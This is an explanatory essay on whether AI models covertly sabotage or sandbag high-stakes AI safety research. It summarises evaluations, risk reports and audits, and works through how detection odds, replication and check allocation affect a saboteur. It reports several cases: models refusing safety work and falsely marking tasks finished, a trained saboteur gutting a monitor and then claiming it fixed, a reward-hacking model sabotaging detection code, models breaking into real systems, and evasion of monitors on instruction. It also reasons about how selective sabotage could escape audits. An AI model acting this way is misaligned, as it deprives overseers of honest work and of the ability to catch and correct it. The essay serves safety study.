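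Experts still did some things better than Claude Fable 5.1. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. The model rarely repeated an experiment to check its results. Anyone who can't tell a real improvement from noise will also misjudge which results call for a decision. As long as people are better at this, they have a reason to keep making these judgements, even when a model has designed and run the experiments.

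## Have AI models been seen to do worse on the tasks that matter most?

A model that can tell which tasks matter is dangerous only if it would use that knowledge to sabotage them. Nobody appears to have reported a model that picked out the most valuable tasks and sabotaged them on its own initiative, but hardly anyone has designed a test to look for this behavior. Researchers have more often studied whether models can sabotage work when told to, and whether they do so without being asked.

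Models can underperform when instructed to. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 model, to evade its monitors, Astra deliberately did poor work on evaluations without being detected. Following such an instruction requires ability but no motive, so this result can't show what Astra would do in ordinary work. OpenAI also reports that, in its alignment tests overall, Astra was less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions.

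### Simulated safety research

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested directly whether models sabotage safety research without being asked to. Its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* covers Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model plays a research assistant in a simulated Anthropic, with tools that imitate those of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A second model plays the user and makes up the tools' output. If the tested model refuses or says it may be in a test, the second model can rewind the conversation and try another approach.

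AISI varies the purpose of the research, the threat of replacement, the activity, and how independently the model works. One safety purpose is to make models less inclined to preserve themselves. AISI creates the threat by making the tested model the subject of the research. The activity might be generating training data, summarising experiments on different versions of a model, or choosing monitors to flag suspicious use. The tested model either helps a user step by step or works alone until it reports that it has finished.

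Choosing monitors is almost the same decision the safety team faces in the running example, so at least some of these scenarios involve work that would matter a great deal if it were real.

A grading model flagged a small share of runs as sabotage. AISI staff read some of the flagged runs and found only false alarms, mostly cases where the tested model had made a poor choice but justified it reasonably. Their best guess is that models occasionally misunderstood the scenario. They did not confirm sabotage by any of the four models.

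This is reassuring, but the method could have missed some sabotage. People checked runs that the grader had flagged, so they were unlikely to notice anything it missed, and AISI had no genuine examples of sabotage to tune the grader on. AISI also couldn't see GPT-5's reasoning. The case study gives rates but not the total number of runs, so it's hard to say how rare sabotage would have to be to go undetected.

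UK AISI's April 2026 follow-up, *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, tested four newer Claude models (Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and pre-release versions of Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview) in 297 scenarios. Each model had to complete whole tasks alone. AISI again found no spontaneous sabotage, and again traced the few cases the grader flagged to errors by the grader.

A clean record over 297 scenarios is stronger evidence against frequent sabotage than against rare sabotage. If a model went through each scenario once and sabotaged 1% of such tasks at random, it would have roughly a 5% chance of sabotaging none of them. At a rate of one task in a thousand, the chance would be about 74%. Sabotage wouldn't be random, though. AISI chose scenarios in which a model opposed to safety research would have a motive, so a model that wanted to hold back all such research should have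 acted in many of them, but one that was waiting for a single decisive task might have acted in none.

UK AISI also tested what models do when sabotage is already under way, by having them continue a task that another model had started to sabotage. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4% and Opus 4.6 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. In 65% of the cases where it had sabotage reasoning in its history and carried on, Mythos Preview also presented its work in a way that didn't match its own reasoning, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and AISI doesn't know why.

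A model may never face this situation in real use, so the test is weaker evidence than the unprompted test. But companies pass work from one model to another. If one model started to sabotage an important experiment, the models that took over might not always repair the damage, even if they would never have started the sabotage themselves.

### Refusing to help

AISI did find many open refusals. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research, much more than with everyday research. Sometimes they objected to the aim of the research, for example by arguing that a model's wish to preserve itself can be valid. In other cases they said that an AI system shouldn't take part in its own training, or that the change was too large to make without human approval. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 refused far less.

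The purpose of the research accounted for most of the difference in refusals. Removing the threat of replacement had no effect on refusals overall, which counts against the idea that these models were mainly protecting themselves. Opus 4.5 refused somewhat less when it could reason first, because it sometimes concluded that it was overthinking the request.

A refusal scores 0 for quality, but it isn't sabotage, because the model refuses openly and the team can give the task to someone else. Still, the models clearly did worse on safety research without anyone telling them to. A company that measured only their everyday research would have overestimated how much safety work it could get from them.

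When they worked alone, both models often used the reporting tool to mark a task as finished when they had not attempted it. They sometimes did the work after two or three automated reminders. A company that counted these reports without checking the work would record the tasks as complete.

The refusals don't seem to depend on the value of the task. AISI researchers encountered two in their own work. Sonnet 4.5 refused to help format some text because the text described test scenarios like the ones above, though formatting is among the most minor tasks in a project with thousands of them. It also refused to help edit transcripts so that a tested model would claim to be in real use. Sonnet 4.5 agreed after a researcher explained in writing why the work was important, but Opus 4.5 still refused.

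Newer models have largely stopped refusing safety research tasks. UK AISI found almost no refusals by Opus 4.7 or Mythos Preview. This makes the models more useful for that research, but it also means refusals would no longer reveal a model's objections to the work.

### When importance gives the test away

AISI's results apply to real research only if models behave the same way in tests as they do in real work. Across all the scenarios in the case study, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with it. Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% and 17.1%. Models often said this and then carried on as if the work were real, so these figures don't show how often suspicion changed what they did.

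AISI also measured whether models could recognise a test when asked to. It gave them pairs of transcripts, one from its own staff's use of Claude Code and one from its simulation, and asked which was the test. When both came from ordinary programming tasks, the best model was right only 62% of the time. When the simulated transcript came from a sabotage scenario, models did much better, and they often explained their choice by saying that the situation was sensitive and the stakes were high. In the April follow-up, all four models could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked.

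To find out whether a model would sabotage the most important tasks, researchers have to give it tasks that look important. But models use apparent importance as one sign that they are being tested, so a saboteur that wanted to avoid exposure would behave well on these tasks.

AISI's partial answer is that a model's behaviour in the test is still a fair guide to its behaviour at work if real tasks of the same kind would make it just as suspicious. A cautious saboteur might then avoid sabotaging real high-stakes tasks too, for fear that they were tests. The argument fails if the model finds a feature that distinguishes real tasks from tests. For example, a model that has worked on a project for months may have good reason to believe that the deciding experiment is real.

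A model can also behave worse when it suspects that its situation isn't real. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security exercises. Researchers had told the models they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 kept reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. In later replicas of these situations, it was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. When Anthropic re-created the Mythos 5 incident, the two newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated.

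A test can overstate misbehaviour if the model thinks nothing real is at stake, or understate it if the model is trying to make a good impression. Counting how often models mention tests doesn't show which is happening.

The incidents weren't sabotage. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight, and it attributes the behaviour to recklessness and biased reasoning. However, it admits that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. The audits had never included a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. A clean audit is only informative about situations similar to the ones it covered.

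### Other signs of covert underperformance

Some older tests found models misbehaving covertly. In 2025, Apollo Research reported on training two OpenAI models not to do this. Across 26 evaluations, which covered sabotage and sandbagging among other things, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. A few serious cases remained, including some where the model considered its safety rules and broke them anyway.

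The fall is large, but Apollo's percentages count covert actions and don't measure how much each one mattered. In the earlier thousand-task example, a model that spoiled four tasks, or 0.4% of the total, would destroy 20% of the value if all four were among the ten important ones.

As of November 2026, current models "do not appear to sabotage on their own", according to *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026). The paper adds that some models have shown signs of covert underperformance, and cites an OpenAI report on safety research tasks, updated that month. These signs are more relevant here than anything a model does on instruction, because covert underperformance is close to what others call sandbagging. But it would count as targeted sabotage only if the model did it deliberately and mainly on the tasks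 with the most at stake.

### A saboteur that nobody set out to train

Models can learn to cheat in training, a behavior called reward hacking. Developers reward a model for reaching a measurable goal, such as passing a set of software tests, and the model may find a way to get the reward without doing what they wanted.

The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an experiment that Anthropic published in November 2025. Researchers gave a model hints about manipulating its rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. The model cheated, and it also began to deceive people and sabotage work.

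In one of the tests, which involved code for safety research, the model sabotaged the code 12% of the time in a way that would make it harder for researchers to detect reward hacking, according to a summary by the security company Evoke Security (2025). It apparently did this so that it could keep cheating.

This comes closer to targeted sabotage than anything in AISI's tests. Sabotaging a program that detects cheating could do a lot of damage, because researchers would use it on many training runs and one flaw could affect every result. But the program also threatened the behaviour the model had learned, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model was more inclined to sabotage the work because it was important or because it threatened that behaviour. To find out, researchers would have to compare more and less important tasks that posed an equal threat.

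The training was also artificial because the researchers supplied the hints, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model would discover such cheats by itself. The 12% figure describes only this model and isn't an estimate for the models companies use. The experiment does show that a model can acquire a motive for sabotage even though nobody trained it to sabotage anything.

Later work suggests that such a model could be hard to recognise. *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, a 2026 post, describes "Hacker-Opus", a model that its developers trained to reward hack. It joined in every simulated version of several recent cyberattacks, while the model before this training never made an unauthorised attack. Yet normal behavioural alignment tests showed little sign of a problem. Hacker-Opus is another deliberately constructed model, but the result weakens the case for trusting a deployed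 model because it passed the usual tests.

### Code that gets worse when the subject changes

The quality of a model's work can also depend on a task's subject without the model planning to do worse. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes tests of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The security company wrote 50 programming tasks and combined them with 121 descriptions of whom the code was for, which had no bearing on how to write it. It ran every combination five times, making 30,250 requests per model.

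When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% of DeepSeek-R1's answers had serious security flaws, compared with 19% when the prompt had no such description. The model also refused to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, in 45% of cases, sometimes after working out a full plan for the task.

The Tibet figure comes from 250 answers, so it has a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points even if the answers are independent. CrowdStrike also picked it from 121 descriptions, so it probably overstates the typical effect. The general pattern is more convincing, because CrowdStrike found significantly less secure code when the prompt mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong. Another language model graded the answers, and it was 91% accurate at identifying insecure code in a sample of 85 that a person also scored.

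In another test, CrowdStrike asked the model to build a complete website for a Uyghur community. The result looked finished, but anyone could open its user management page without logging in. Repeated attempts all had severe flaws. Websites for a football fan club also had flaws, but much milder ones.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow the Chinese government's political line may have taught the model to associate certain names with something bad, and that this affected the code it writes. CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to be sure. If this explanation is right, the model's code was worse in some cases even though neither DeepSeek nor the model intended this.

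The drop is also far smaller than in the earlier examples of sabotage. Suppose 1% of a company's tasks involve sensitive subjects and hold half of the value, and that secure code scores 1 and insecure code scores 0. An 8-point drop on these tasks lowers the uniform average *Q* by less than a tenth of a percentage point and the value-weighted usefulness *U* by about 4 points. The company would lose some value without seeing it in the uniform average, but far less than half.

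Two of the descriptions CrowdStrike used, "for a critical infrastructure system" and "in a highly sensitive environment", make the code sound more important without mentioning politics. But CrowdStrike reports results only for the political subjects, so its test doesn't show whether the model wrote worse code when more seemed to depend on it.

### An audit of known saboteurs

Anthropic has also checked whether its audits would catch a saboteur before release. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work done for Anthropic, but not to hide it. In one blatant case, a model asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing removed everything the monitor was meant to look for, then reported that the monitor was fixed.

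The sabotaging models selected work by who it was for, not by how valuable it was. Their training included normal, helpful answers to requests unrelated to Anthropic. In most tests on such requests, they sabotaged no more than harmless models did. Their scores on standard capability benchmarks also didn't differ significantly from those of the harmless models, so the scores alone wouldn't have revealed the sabotage.

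For the audit, an automated agent put the three saboteurs and two harmless models through about 700 kinds of scenario and produced roughly 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who didn't know which models were saboteurs then had two hours to tell them apart. He classified all five correctly, putting the chance that a model was a saboteur above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

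The agent alone would have caught only one of the three. For the other two, neither its summary nor its average scores stood out from those for the harmless models. The agent had almost always flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but averaging over thousands of them hid this evidence. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

The audit was harder than it would usually be because the harmless models also misbehaved more than the models Anthropic releases. If they had behaved as well as the released models, the averages alone would have been enough to identify all three saboteurs. But the saboteurs also made the audit easier by sabotaging some programming work that had nothing to do with Anthropic.

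A model that sabotaged selectively would be much harder to catch. These models were willing to spoil almost any work for Anthropic, so the agent had many chances to provoke them, and a single deleted folder or stated intention was enough to expose them. If a model did slightly worse work than it could, each transcript might look like an honest mistake. Auditors would have to compare its average performance across many tasks, and Treutlein and colleagues haven't seen their automated agents do this well. If a model would spoil only an experiment that decides something important, the audit would have to offer it one that it believed was real.

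## Is sabotage of a few key tasks easier or harder to notice than widespread poor work?

A saboteur that spoils only a few tasks gives people few chances to catch it. But people check important results more carefully, and a very damaging act tends to be easier to notice than a slow script or a slightly worse plot. Which effect is larger depends on how much extra attention important tasks get, and on whether people who see bad work can tell that it was deliberate.

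### How the number of acts affects discovery

Suppose, for illustration, that people have a 2% chance of noticing any one act of sabotage, independently of the others. The probability that they miss all of *n* acts is then 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>. For ten acts this is 82%, so they have an 18% chance of noticing at least one. For 500 acts it is about 0.004%, so they will almost certainly notice at least one.

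A saboteur that can recognise important tasks therefore needs fewer acts and runs less risk of being noticed. For the earlier lognormal example with σ = 2, the table shows how many tasks in a thousand a saboteur has to ruin to destroy half the value, and the chance that people notice at least one act.

| Targeting accuracy *r* | Tasks it has to ruin | Chance that people notice at least one |
|---|---|---|
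| 0 | 500 | over 99.9% |
| 0.3 | 274 | 99.6% |
| 0.5 | 159 | 96% |
| 0.75 | 67 | 74% |
| 1 | 23 | 37% |

Extra scrutiny of important tasks can cancel this advantage, but only if it makes sabotage much more likely to be noticed. Ruining one task worth 100 does as much damage as ruining a hundred tasks worth 1 each. If each act of sabotage on an ordinary task has a 2% chance of being noticed, there is an 87% chance that people notice at least one of the hundred. So a check on the important task needs an 87% chance of revealing the sabotage, or the saboteur is safer attacking that task. For a task worth ten times as much as an ordinary one, the check needs only an 18% chance.

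The calculation overestimates the checkers' chance of noticing sabotage for two reasons. First, it assumes that each act gives them an independent chance of discovery, but they may be unable to recognise a whole type of bad work. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they can't recognise this type at all, and that otherwise they notice 4% of acts. The average is still 2%. Their chance of noticing at least one of ten acts is 17%, almost the same as before, but their chance of noticing at least one of 500 is only 50%. Widespread poor work can therefore be much harder to notice than the calculation suggests.

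The calculation also equates noticing bad work with recognising sabotage. Someone who notices that a model has written an inefficient script will probably fix it and move on. Suppose people see 2% of the poor work but recognise only one in a hundred of those cases as deliberate. Each act then has a 0.02% chance of exposing the saboteur, and 500 acts expose it about 10% of the time. Now suppose a saboteur commits ten targeted acts, each also with a 2% chance of being seen, but so blatant that anyone who sees one recognises it as sabotage. Those ten acts expose it about 18% of the time. With these numbers, the targeted saboteur is more likely to be caught, although it acts a fiftieth as often.

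### What replication protects against

People are also more likely to check important results by repeating the work. Replication is especially useful against targeted sabotage because it can protect a decision even if nobody discovers the sabotage.

Suppose an honest run of the experiment that decides between the two monitors gives the right answer 90% of the time. If a saboteur runs it and reports the wrong answer, and the team relies on that run alone, the team adopts the worse monitor. If two other groups also run the experiment honestly and the team goes with the majority, it chooses correctly whenever both of those groups are right, which is 81% of the time. With three honest runs, it would choose correctly 97% of the time. So replication recovers most of the value, even if the team suspects no one.

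A second run is much less useful for identifying the saboteur. An honest second run would contradict a sabotaged result 90% of the time, but two honest runs also contradict each other 18% of the time. If the team initially puts the chance of sabotage at 1%, one contradiction raises it to only about 5%. The sensible response is to find out why the runs differ, which the team would want to do anyway.

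This depends on the runs being independent. If the same model does all three, it can spoil all three, and their agreement will make the team more confident in the wrong answer. The same problem arises without any ill intent when two groups share faulty scoring code. Replication also repeats any flaw in the plan. If the experiment tests the monitors on the wrong kind of danger, all three runs will favour the wrong monitor, even if they are carried out perfectly.

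Few teams can repeat every task. In the example with ten important tasks in a thousand, running those ten twice more adds 20 runs, or 2% more work if all tasks take equally long. Running all thousand twice more would triple the work. In practice, an important experiment is often much larger than a routine repair, so 2% is probably too low.

### Anthropic's two ratings

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic considered monitoring a weaker safeguard against diffuse sandbagging than against targeted sabotage. This seems at odds with the number of chances to catch each one, since diffuse sandbagging takes many acts and targeted sabotage takes few. The table gives Anthropic's ratings for Claude Opus 4.6, its main model at the time.

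| | Diffuse sandbagging on safety research | Targeted sabotage of safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour needed for a catastrophe | High frequency, low complexity | Low frequency, high complexity |
| Reassurance from the model's apparent lack of inclination | Strong | Moderate |
| Reassurance from monitoring and related safeguards | Weak | Moderate |

The difference in the last row makes sense if sabotage is harder to recognize than to come across. Anthropic describes targeted acts that would look fairly clearly misaligned to anyone who saw them, but that are rare enough for people to overlook. Diffuse sandbagging looks like ordinary poor performance.

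In assessing the risk of diffuse sandbagging, Anthropic relies mainly on its judgement that the model isn't inclined to do it. To do catastrophic harm this way, a model would have to hold back repeatedly in unrelated situations, which would take consistent goals that Anthropic thinks its tests would have revealed. This reasoning is weaker for a rare act, because a model with no lasting wish to do harm might still behave badly in an unusual situation that disrupts its normal character. Anthropic finds it "somewhat unlikely" that such situations would coincide with the best opportunities for sabotage.

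Another of its reasons is that the company avoids relying heavily on any one experiment, which makes it hard for a model to lead the research far astray with a few acts. The most likely targets are the highest-stakes experiments among those where people have some reason to trust the model's contribution. This set is smaller than the set of all high-stakes experiments, but it grows as people trust models with more work.

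Anthropic also thinks that it doesn't have to catch most attempts. People could reverse most of the harm if they found it reasonably quickly, and one discovery would prompt a search for the rest. A handful of clear cases could lead the company to withdraw the model from important work or modify it heavily. This argument is good when a model makes many attempts. If it makes only ten, people have an 18% chance of catching at least one when each attempt has a 2% chance of being caught, and an 89% chance when each has a 20% chance. Finding the harm quickly enough is also hard when the research feeds into a decision next week.

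### How much can slow work cost?

In February, Claude did not commonly do any critical part of Anthropic's research without frequent human participation and review. The company therefore thought selective sandbagging was unlikely to more than quadruple the time needed for a specific experiment or safeguard. It considered this only weak reassurance, and expected it to weaken further as models do more safety research on their own.

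The loss from a fourfold slowdown depends on which tasks slow down and how the team responds. In the thousand-task example, suppose every task normally takes the same time and the model does good work, only slowly. If the ten important tasks take four times as long, the team has to drop 30 ordinary tasks to make time for them and loses 1.5% of the total value. If every task takes four times as long, the team finishes only 250 of them. It would still get 62% of the value by doing the important tasks first, compared with an average of 25% in random order. Unequal value makes a team more vulnerable to targeted sabotage, but it also limits the loss from a general slowdown if the team knows which tasks matter most.

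A delay does more harm when there is a deadline. If the experiment on the monitors should take three weeks but takes twelve, and the company has to choose in six, the result comes too late to inform the decision. The estimate also covers only the time the work takes. Anthropic's examples of sandbagging include reporting fake data and offering false conclusions, and a false conclusion that people believe can do more harm than a delay.

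Anthropic is not confident that it would notice diffuse sandbagging, even though the model might do measurably worse at safety research than at other work. Uneven performance is normal because research areas differ substantially in difficulty and in the infrastructure they use.

More data wouldn't solve this. Suppose a model succeeds at 90% of ordinary tasks and 85% of safety tasks. With 500 tasks of each kind, the gap is about 2.4 standard errors, which might be chance. With 5,000 of each, it is 7.6 standard errors, too large to plausibly be chance. But the company still wouldn't know whether the model was holding back or safety research was harder. The wide spread in OpenAI's success rates shows how much results can differ between tasks without sabotage.

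Anthropic finds some reassurance in how it trains its models. Training on many coding and machine-learning tasks with checkable answers discourages sandbagging on similar tasks, and this probably carries over somewhat to safety experiments. Successive models have also improved on safety-relevant test tasks in much the same way as on tests of general capability. But the company didn't train directly for performance on safety-specific tasks, and it rated this reassurance weak too. Steady improvement on tests is also poor evidence of how a model would handle a few real decisions that matter far more than the rest.

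### How the assessments changed in 2026

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the overall risk "very low, but not fully negligible", and the February report left this essentially unchanged. These ratings cover every route to catastrophe through a model's misaligned actions, not just the two kinds of research sabotage.

In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assessed Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that people used more autonomously, and rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic judged Mythos Preview its best-aligned release so far, but the model was also better at working around restrictions and sometimes did so to finish a difficult task. The company had also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It didn't think these errors posed significant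 risks with this model, but said the same rigour would be insufficient for more capable ones.

The update also renamed the second pathway from "targeted sabotage" to "targeted undermining". The new definition excludes honest mistakes, which the February definition included, but covers misaligned acts even if the model didn't intend to increase the risk of disaster. For example, a model could undermine safety research by falsifying a result merely to finish its task.

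In its update, Anthropic wrote that some accidental forms of misalignment mainly pose a risk where rare acts are enough and the situations that trigger them also happen to be good opportunities to do damage. It expected such coincidences to be "rare, but possible". It also accepted that a model could in principle decide that it must not be caught, and so do nothing wrong, or nothing anyone would notice, for many months. A clean record in use would then be poor evidence of good intentions. Anthropic thought this very unlikely for Opus 4.6 and earlier models, because it would have expected to see some less careful failures along the way. It gave its experience with earlier models less weight than before, because the jump in capability to Mythos Preview was larger than previous ones.

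The August report covered Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and cited recent cybersecurity incidents. The break-ins by its own models, described earlier, weren't sabotage, so the higher rating doesn't mean anyone had found a model sabotaging research. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, says the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose "low" because it had become less certain of them.

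The August report also distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which appears across a broad range of situations, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in particular ones. A model could do catastrophic targeted damage with context-dependent misalignment alone. Anthropic calls unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment "very unlikely". It claims only that the expected harm from context-dependent misalignment is low, and the report lists as a limitation that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects.

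For reversible threats other than diffuse sandbagging, the report makes the repeated-chances argument. Targeted undermining is one of these threats, since the irreversible threats the report discusses are mainly models escaping or running without permission. The LessWrong post *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic* lays out the argument. A model that did harmful things would probably make several attempts. Many of these would happen where the company is watching, so it would probably detect at least one and could then limit the harm.

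The argument therefore depends mainly on how many times a model must attempt sabotage. Poor foresight, replication and multiple lines of research all force a saboteur to act more often, and the argument is stronger when more of these apply. It is weakest when a model can recognise a result as decisive, nobody will repeat the work and people will act on it soon. A company can address the last two conditions by repeating the work and waiting longer before acting on it.

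Anthropic argues that diffuse sandbagging is unlikely to cause a catastrophe and that people might catch it. thezvi mostly agrees, at least for now. He thinks a model that consciously held back would probably get caught over time, and that the effects are unlikely to be large enough to matter much yet. But a model may also work badly because it lacks motivation, without planning to hold back. He thinks this already happens to some extent and would be harder to catch.

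He is more sceptical of the argument about repeated attempts, which depends on a dangerous act standing out from the misbehaviour that people already see and tolerate. It might not stand out. He also questions whether context-dependent misalignment is any safer than the pervasive kind, since the context that triggers it could be a situation where the model has a lot to gain. Bad behaviour would then coincide with good opportunities more often than by chance, contrary to what Anthropic expected in April. Nobody has shown that current models behave like this, but it is the pattern that would make targeted sabotage dangerous.

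The cybersecurity incidents give some evidence that a few serious acts in a very large amount of work can escape attention at first. By thezvi's account, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during the evaluations, and in three incidents they broke into real systems. Anthropic didn't notice until it reviewed its records after the events at OpenAI. Once it had a reason to look, it found the incidents, as its argument about searching for the rest would predict. But the models weren't trying to hide what they had done, so this is weak evidence about how easily people would notice sabotage by a model that was trying to hide it.

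### What METR reviewed

METR, the outside organisation that spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research, published two reviews of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based one of them, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and called it "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part, but METR says that Anthropic removed nothing and that no conclusion changed. Such a review can test whether the conclusions follow from the stated evidence, but it can't do much to establish whether that evidence is complete.

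METR's second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), concerns the risk that AI speeds up AI research. METR had far more access this time and drew on a private version of the report and extensive other unpublished data. It agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress because of automation.

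This disagreement matters for sabotage because Anthropic's February estimate, that sandbagging could make an experiment take at most about four times as long, depended on people taking part in all critical research. If models have sped up research as much as METR thinks possible, they are probably doing more of it with less human involvement, and the estimate may no longer hold.

### Dividing checks between important and random work

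Financial auditors have a similar problem, because they can't examine every transaction. They call an error material if it could reasonably change a decision based on the accounts. A common rule of thumb sets the threshold at 5% of pre-tax profit, so for a company with $10 million in pre-tax profit, an error of $500,000 would be material. Auditors typically examine every item large enough to contain a material error by itself and sample the rest.

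Auditors also allow for errors that matter only when added together. For their detailed work they use a threshold lower than the official one, often between half and three-quarters of it, which leaves room for small errors they don't find. Auditing standards also require some unpredictability in what auditors check, since employees who commit fraud may know what they usually look at.

Auditors have a large advantage over a safety team because invoices have amounts printed on them. But even auditors can't always rely on recorded amounts, because a debt that a company leaves out of its accounts has no recorded amount. So they also trace payments made after the end of the year back to see whether the company already owed the money by then. A safety team can likewise trace a decision back to the tasks it depended on, and may find a small function that nobody had listed as important.

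Suppose the safety team can check 50 of its 1,000 tasks, and a check always reveals sabotage. Task value is lognormal with σ = 2, and the team's guesses about importance have an accuracy of 0.5. The table compares three ways to use the checks. The last two columns assume the saboteur spoils only tasks outside the 50 the team considers most important.

| How the team uses 50 checks | Value covered | Chance of catching a saboteur that spoils 10 tasks | Chance if it spoils 100 tasks |
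|---|---|---|---|
| All on the tasks it considers most important | 26% | 0% | 0% |
| 40 on those tasks, 10 at random among the rest | 23% | 10% | 67% |
| All at random | 5% | 40% | over 99% |

Moving ten checks to random tasks lowers the team's coverage by about three percentage points, but a saboteur who does widespread damage outside the list now risks being caught. Ten random checks are still unlikely to catch a few acts of sabotage on important tasks that the team has misjudged. Random checks and checks on important-looking work protect against different threats, and the right division between them depends on how well the team can guess which tasks are important. If its guesses are nearly perfect, almost all the checks should go to the top of the list, but directing the checks gains nothing if the guesses are no better than chance.

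The team can also use random checks to learn how good its guesses are, for instance by finding tasks that mattered much more than anyone thought. This is slow. In this example, the 23 most valuable tasks hold half the value, but ten random checks would include at least one of them only about a fifth of the time.

### Reserving costly safeguards for the riskiest tasks

Some safeguards take too much time to use everywhere, such as having people redo work without the model. One proposal in AI control is to reserve them for the few tasks where sabotage would do the most harm and let the model do the rest under less time-consuming ones. The proposal is very attractive when the stakes are unequal. If a safeguard triples the time a task takes, using it on every task cuts the team's output to a third. Using it only on the ten important tasks in a thousand adds 2% to the total time and protects half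 the value.

The benefit falls quickly if the team picks the wrong tasks. If it identifies only six of the ten, the other four, which hold 20% of the total value, go without the safeguard. In the lognormal example, a team that protects 1% of its tasks and guesses their values with an accuracy of 0.5 covers only about a quarter as much value as it would if it knew the true values. Picking the wrong tasks can also make matters worse, because people may relax about everything that isn't on the list.

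A list of the most valuable tasks also leaves out routine checks that add little when done well but do great harm if the team believes a reversed result. The team should therefore rank tasks by how much it could lose if the work were wrong, including losses in everything that depends on that work.

It may be easier to attach the safeguard to decisions than to tasks. For example, people could independently repeat the whole comparison before the team adopts a monitor. There are far fewer big decisions than tasks, and a team usually knows when it is making one. But this safeguard would miss results that change what researchers believe and which ideas they drop without ever leading to a formal decision.

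## How can usefulness be measured by value instead of by task count?

Calculating value-weighted usefulness, *U*, requires a value for every task. Most tasks don't come with one, but paid jobs have a price. Benchmarks built from paid work show how much a model's score can differ when evaluators count dollars instead of tasks.

### Projects completed and dollars earned

SWE-Lancer, a 2025 benchmark, tests whether models could earn $1 million from freelance software engineering. The Remote Labor Index applies the same idea to many kinds of freelance work. Its main measure, the automation rate, is the percentage of its 240 projects on which human evaluators judge the model's work at least as good as the professional's. Its "dollars earned" is the total price of these successful projects. If each project is scored 1 or 0, the automation rate is the uniform average *Q*, and dollars earned divided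 by the price of all 240 projects, $143,991, is *U* with price as the weight.

Mazeika and colleagues report both measures for the agents they tested in 2025. They ran GPT-5 with a command line and, separately, with tools for operating a computer through its screen.

| Agent | Projects completed | Share of projects | Dollars earned | Share of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | 2.5% | $1,720 | 1.2% |
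| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 2.1% | $1,280 | 0.9% |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 2.1% | $858 | 0.6% |
| GPT-5, command line | 4 | 1.7% | $1,180 | 0.8% |
| ChatGPT agent | 3 | 1.3% | $520 | 0.4% |
| GPT-5, screen | 2 | 0.8% | $858 | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 0.8% | $210 | 0.1% |

Grok 4 and Sonnet 4.5 each completed five projects, but Grok 4 earned a third less money. It earned exactly as much as the screen version of GPT-5, which completed two projects.

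Every agent earned a smaller share of the dollars than the share of projects it completed. This may be because expensive projects are harder, but it could also be chance. The mean price is about three times the median, so a few projects picked at random will more often than not be cheaper than average. A single project can also change the dollar figures a lot. Completing one $10,000 project would have earned an agent almost six times what Manus earned in total, but would have added only one to that agent's count of completed projects.

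Another measure, which Mazeika and colleagues call autoflation, accounts for the cost of running the model. It is the percentage saved on a set of projects by using the cheapest acceptable version of each, human or AI. Suppose three projects are priced at $100, $200 and $700, and a model completes only the first, at a cost of $10. The total falls from $1,000 to $910, so autoflation is 9%. If running the model on that project had cost $120, autoflation would be 0, although its dollars earned would still be $100. Autoflation comes closer to usefulness as people experience it, but it leaves out the time they spend checking whether the work is acceptable.

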